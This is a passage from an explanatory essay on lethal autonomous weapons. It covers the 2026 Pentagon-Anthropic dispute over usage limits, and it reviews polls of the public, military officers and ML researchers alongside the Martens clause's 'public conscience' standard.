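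Legislatures have the best claim to set the main limits, because voters can remove their members and a statute binds both the Department and every supplier, so a careful company would not lose business to a less careful one. Congress could require a person to approve any attack on people and let commanders decide how to organise that approval. But Congress is slow to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) set out issues for Congress in April, but the dispute has so far gone through the courts, and no new statute has settled it.

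Even with good laws, companies would need to be free to admit what their products cannot do. In a brief that MeriTalk reported, seventeen former national security officials warned that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Department dislikes may lead to a designation. A supplier that expects punishment for saying its model is unfit for a task has a reason to keep quiet, and the officers who use the model would then know less about it.

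### How far to believe them

Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of bans could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Refusing despite that risk is better evidence of conviction than publishing principles. But the estimate is Anthropic's own, from a lawsuit in which it had to show harm. A reputation for caution can also attract customers and staff, and the company had a reason to impress investors because it sold shares to the public on 19 November.

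The other companies have incentives too. OpenAI had a contract to defend, and Palantir and Anduril make money by selling armed forces what they ask for. The Department wanted better terms from its suppliers, and its actions did not always match its warnings. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to national security, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft of their contract, "I think we are very close here".

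Signed contracts and sworn court statements are more useful than interviews and blog posts, because a false statement has legal consequences and an opponent can challenge it. But even a contract is evidence only of what the parties agreed to. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, so it had no direct way of knowing whether the Department kept to the two limits while they were in force.

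## What surveys of the public, soldiers and researchers show

Campaigners cite opinion polls partly because of the Martens clause, a provision of the law of war named after a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference. Under the modern version, in Additional Protocol I, people in cases that no treaty covers are still protected by established custom, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so campaigners treat public revulsion as a legal reason to ban them as well as a political one.

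This argument works only if most people object to the weapons and their objection counts as public conscience in the legal sense. Surveys can test only whether people object, and the results depend heavily on the question asked.

### "Killer robots" in 28 countries

The poll that campaigners cite most often is *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), which Ipsos conducted for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Ipsos interviewed 20,505 adults under 75 online between November 2020 and January 2021. It told them that the UN was reviewing weapons "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", and asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. On average, 61% opposed it, 21% supported it and 17% had no opinion.

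Opposition was also 61% in 2018, up from 56% in 2017, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019). In 2021, opposition was highest in Sweden (76%). India was the only country where a majority (56%) supported the weapons, but Ipsos interviewed only 500 people there, and they were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. Stop Killer Robots pointed out that majorities also opposed the weapons in countries developing them, including Russia (58%), the United States (55%) and China (53%).

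Two-thirds of the opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, which is close to the argument from dignity. But opponents could give more than one reason, and 42% worried about technical failures, so the poll doesn't show how many would still object to a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

The campaign also commissioned a YouGov poll of ten European countries in October 2019. YouGov asked whether the respondent's country should "work towards an international ban". Swissinfo's *Poll* reports that 72% in Switzerland and 81% in Ireland said yes. Only 13% across the ten countries said no. Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019) reports that none of the ten governments was working for a new treaty at the time.

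### What changes people's answers

Neither of these questions gave a reason why an army might want such a weapon. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz tested how hearing a reason affects people's views. He repeated a version of a question that the political scientist Charli Carpenter had asked Americans in 2013, when a majority opposed the weapons, and gave some respondents extra information. Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries were developing them, and more willing to use them if doing so would protect American troops.

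*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, in The Colgate Maroon-News, reports a lecture in which Horowitz said that people's moral qualms "go away" once adversaries have the technology. The experiment can't support a claim that strong, because someone may still think these weapons are wrong but think it would be worse to lack them when an enemy has them.

Carpenter's *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) criticised the experiment as a test of the Martens clause. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had wanted to find out how far the opposition extended. Neither kind of question is neutral. A respondent told that a weapon will protect troops has to assume it works, while one told only that it kills without human intervention has no reason to think anyone would gain from it.

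Information about the risks of autonomous weapons also affects support for them. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues told people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China about the risk of hitting the wrong target (*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*). Respondents reacted similarly in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

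### A "defense system" in nine countries

Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from studying satellite images of supply routes, through identifying targets for air strikes, to an "AI-controlled defense system" that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

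The last of these got the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. In the 2021 Ipsos poll, majorities in Britain, the United States and China had opposed autonomous weapons. The wording probably explains part of the difference, because "defense system" sounds protective and "enemy units" does not bring a person to mind. Jungherr and colleagues expect moral objections to matter more for an offensive weapon. But the two polls also used different scales, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came between them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording.

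Survey respondents were more comfortable with software that only identifies targets, the kind of system at issue in Gaza and in the Minab school strike. The survey took place a month before the Minab strike, so it cannot show whether the strike changed people's views.

The belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support for military AI. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived benefits went with 0.45 more points of support. *AI on the Battlefield*, a 2025 study of 2,500 Americans, also found that people who favoured AI in general were more likely to support lethal autonomous weapons. A general belief that AI is useful therefore seems to influence what people accept in war, though these are correlations, and enthusiasm for technology may explain both attitudes.

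The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions had almost no relation to support for the six uses taken together, and lowered support mainly for the fully autonomous weapon. People who saw greater risks in AI supported its military use slightly more. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that a dangerous technology may seem too important to leave to an enemy, but their survey can't test this explanation.

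### Officers who might use the weapons

Carpenter (2013), in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, found that military personnel, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public, and that active-duty troops opposed them most. The result for active-duty troops should be read with caution, since they make up only about 0.5% of American adults and an ordinary national sample of 1,000 would include about five of them.

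Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 for *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). Each officer read nine versions of a scenario in which the US Army adopts "a new AI-enabled military technology against a peer adversary". Lushenko randomly varied features such as the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, and the number of civilian casualties. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he converted to run from 0 to 1.

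| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Control shared between person and machine | 0.68 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Highest level of civilian casualties | 0.47 |

On the original scale, trust averaged 3.7 under shared control and 3.4 under full autonomy, both on the trusting side of the midpoint. Trust fell more than three times as much between the fewest and the most civilian casualties as it did between shared control and full autonomy. Officers were especially wary of using fully autonomous technology to carry out strikes.

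In Lushenko's survey, whether China or Russia had the same technology made no significant difference to trust. This doesn't contradict Horowitz's result, because Horowitz asked about support, and people can want a weapon because a rival has one without being more confident that it will work.

The sample was small and did not represent the whole military. In Brookings' *Trust but verify*, Lushenko describes what appears to be the same survey as a convenience sample with nearly 100 usable responses. The results are also weaker evidence about the "war room" than the title suggests, since the scenarios describe equipment that armies use in the field, not software that advises a president in a crisis. Officers who distrust a weapon may still approve its use, as Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*.

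### Researchers who might build them

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. They asked whether respondents supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on a given military application.

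Among those asked, 58% strongly opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for logistics. Each respondent was asked about only two of the three applications, so the 58% figure comes from roughly 350 people. Some 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. On Google's decision to leave Project Maven, 59% supported it and 9% opposed it.

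Many fewer researchers would probably resign in practice, because they risk nothing by saying in a survey that they would. The results are also seven years old, and they measure what researchers want colleagues to work on, not whether they think armies should use the weapons. Someone might refuse on moral grounds to build a drone and still want Ukraine to have it.

Researchers also trusted the armed forces much less than the public did. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the American military to develop and use AI in the public interest at 0.73, while the American public rated theirs at 1.56 in a 2018 survey. This gap may help explain why protests inside AI companies have been stronger than public opinion alone would suggest.

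### Americans on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Before the Anthropic standoff, a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project found that 60% of Americans distrusted AI somewhat or fully, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026).

Three polls followed within weeks of each other. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) polled 1,976 adults for a Washington think tank on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026) reports a survey of 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose president had publicly criticised the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March.

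| Poll | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | Should a human always make the final decision before any use of lethal force? | 79% yes |
| Rocco | Should such decisions involve meaningful human judgment, rather than be left entirely to AI? | 75% yes |
| Morning Consult | Do companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, whatever the government wants? | 67% yes |
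| Morning Consult | May AI companies restrict uses, or must they give the military full access? | 53% restrict, 29% full access |
| Change Research | Who decides if a company objects to a military use? | 42% the company, 23% a compromise, 17% the military |
| Change Research | Anthropic or Hegseth? | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth |

The first two results are similar but support different rules. Requiring a human to make every final decision would forbid even the radar hunter, since it could kill a radar's crew in a strike that nobody approved. "Meaningful human judgment" is close to the Pentagon's own wording, and a Pentagon official could agree that lethal decisions should not be left "entirely" to AI. Few respondents were probably thinking about this distinction, so the polls are good evidence that Americans want people involved but weak evidence of what kind of involvement they want.

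Morning Consult found that support for company limits fell from 67% to 53% when it mentioned military access as the alternative. Change Research told voters that Anthropic's rules were meant to prevent misuse, while Hegseth believed companies must support national defence "without conditions". That description probably favoured Anthropic, because it left out the Department's main argument, which was about democratic accountability.

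Most Democrats and Republicans want human control, but they disagree about the dispute between Anthropic and Hegseth. In Morning Consult's poll, 81% of each party wanted a human to make the final decision. Change Research found that Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Change Research's claim that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines" contradicts these figures. Voters from military families favoured Anthropic by 44% to 35%.

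Many people who oppose deploying these weapons still support researching them. In the same Morning Consult poll, 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49% wanted research without deployment, and 13% wanted no research.

### Public opinion and public conscience

Lawyers disagree about what the Martens clause does. On a narrow reading, it restates that customary law still applies where no treaty does. On a broader reading, humanity and public conscience are standards in their own right, and a weapon that violates them is unlawful. Opponents of a new treaty can also argue that the clause is irrelevant because existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

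In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the Martens Clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. But it did not conclude that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance, despite decades of protest and many General Assembly resolutions against them. A poll in which 61% of people oppose autonomous weapons is therefore unlikely to persuade a court that those weapons are unlawful.

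Polls also cannot settle whether a weapon is morally wrong. In August 1945, Gallup found that 85% of Americans approved of dropping atomic bombs on Japanese cities. Approval fell considerably over the following decades, but that did not make the bombing worse. Likewise, neither majority opposition to autonomous weapons nor majority support for them in India can prove whether they violate human dignity.

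"Conscience" also suggests considered judgement, and many Americans have heard little about military AI. In a September 2026 poll by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, only 8% had heard "a lot" about its use in the Iran war, according to Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026). A panel of citizens who spent several days questioning officers, lawyers and survivors of strikes would better reflect the public conscience than a short online survey. They might still disagree, and a court would still have to decide whether their verdict had legal force.
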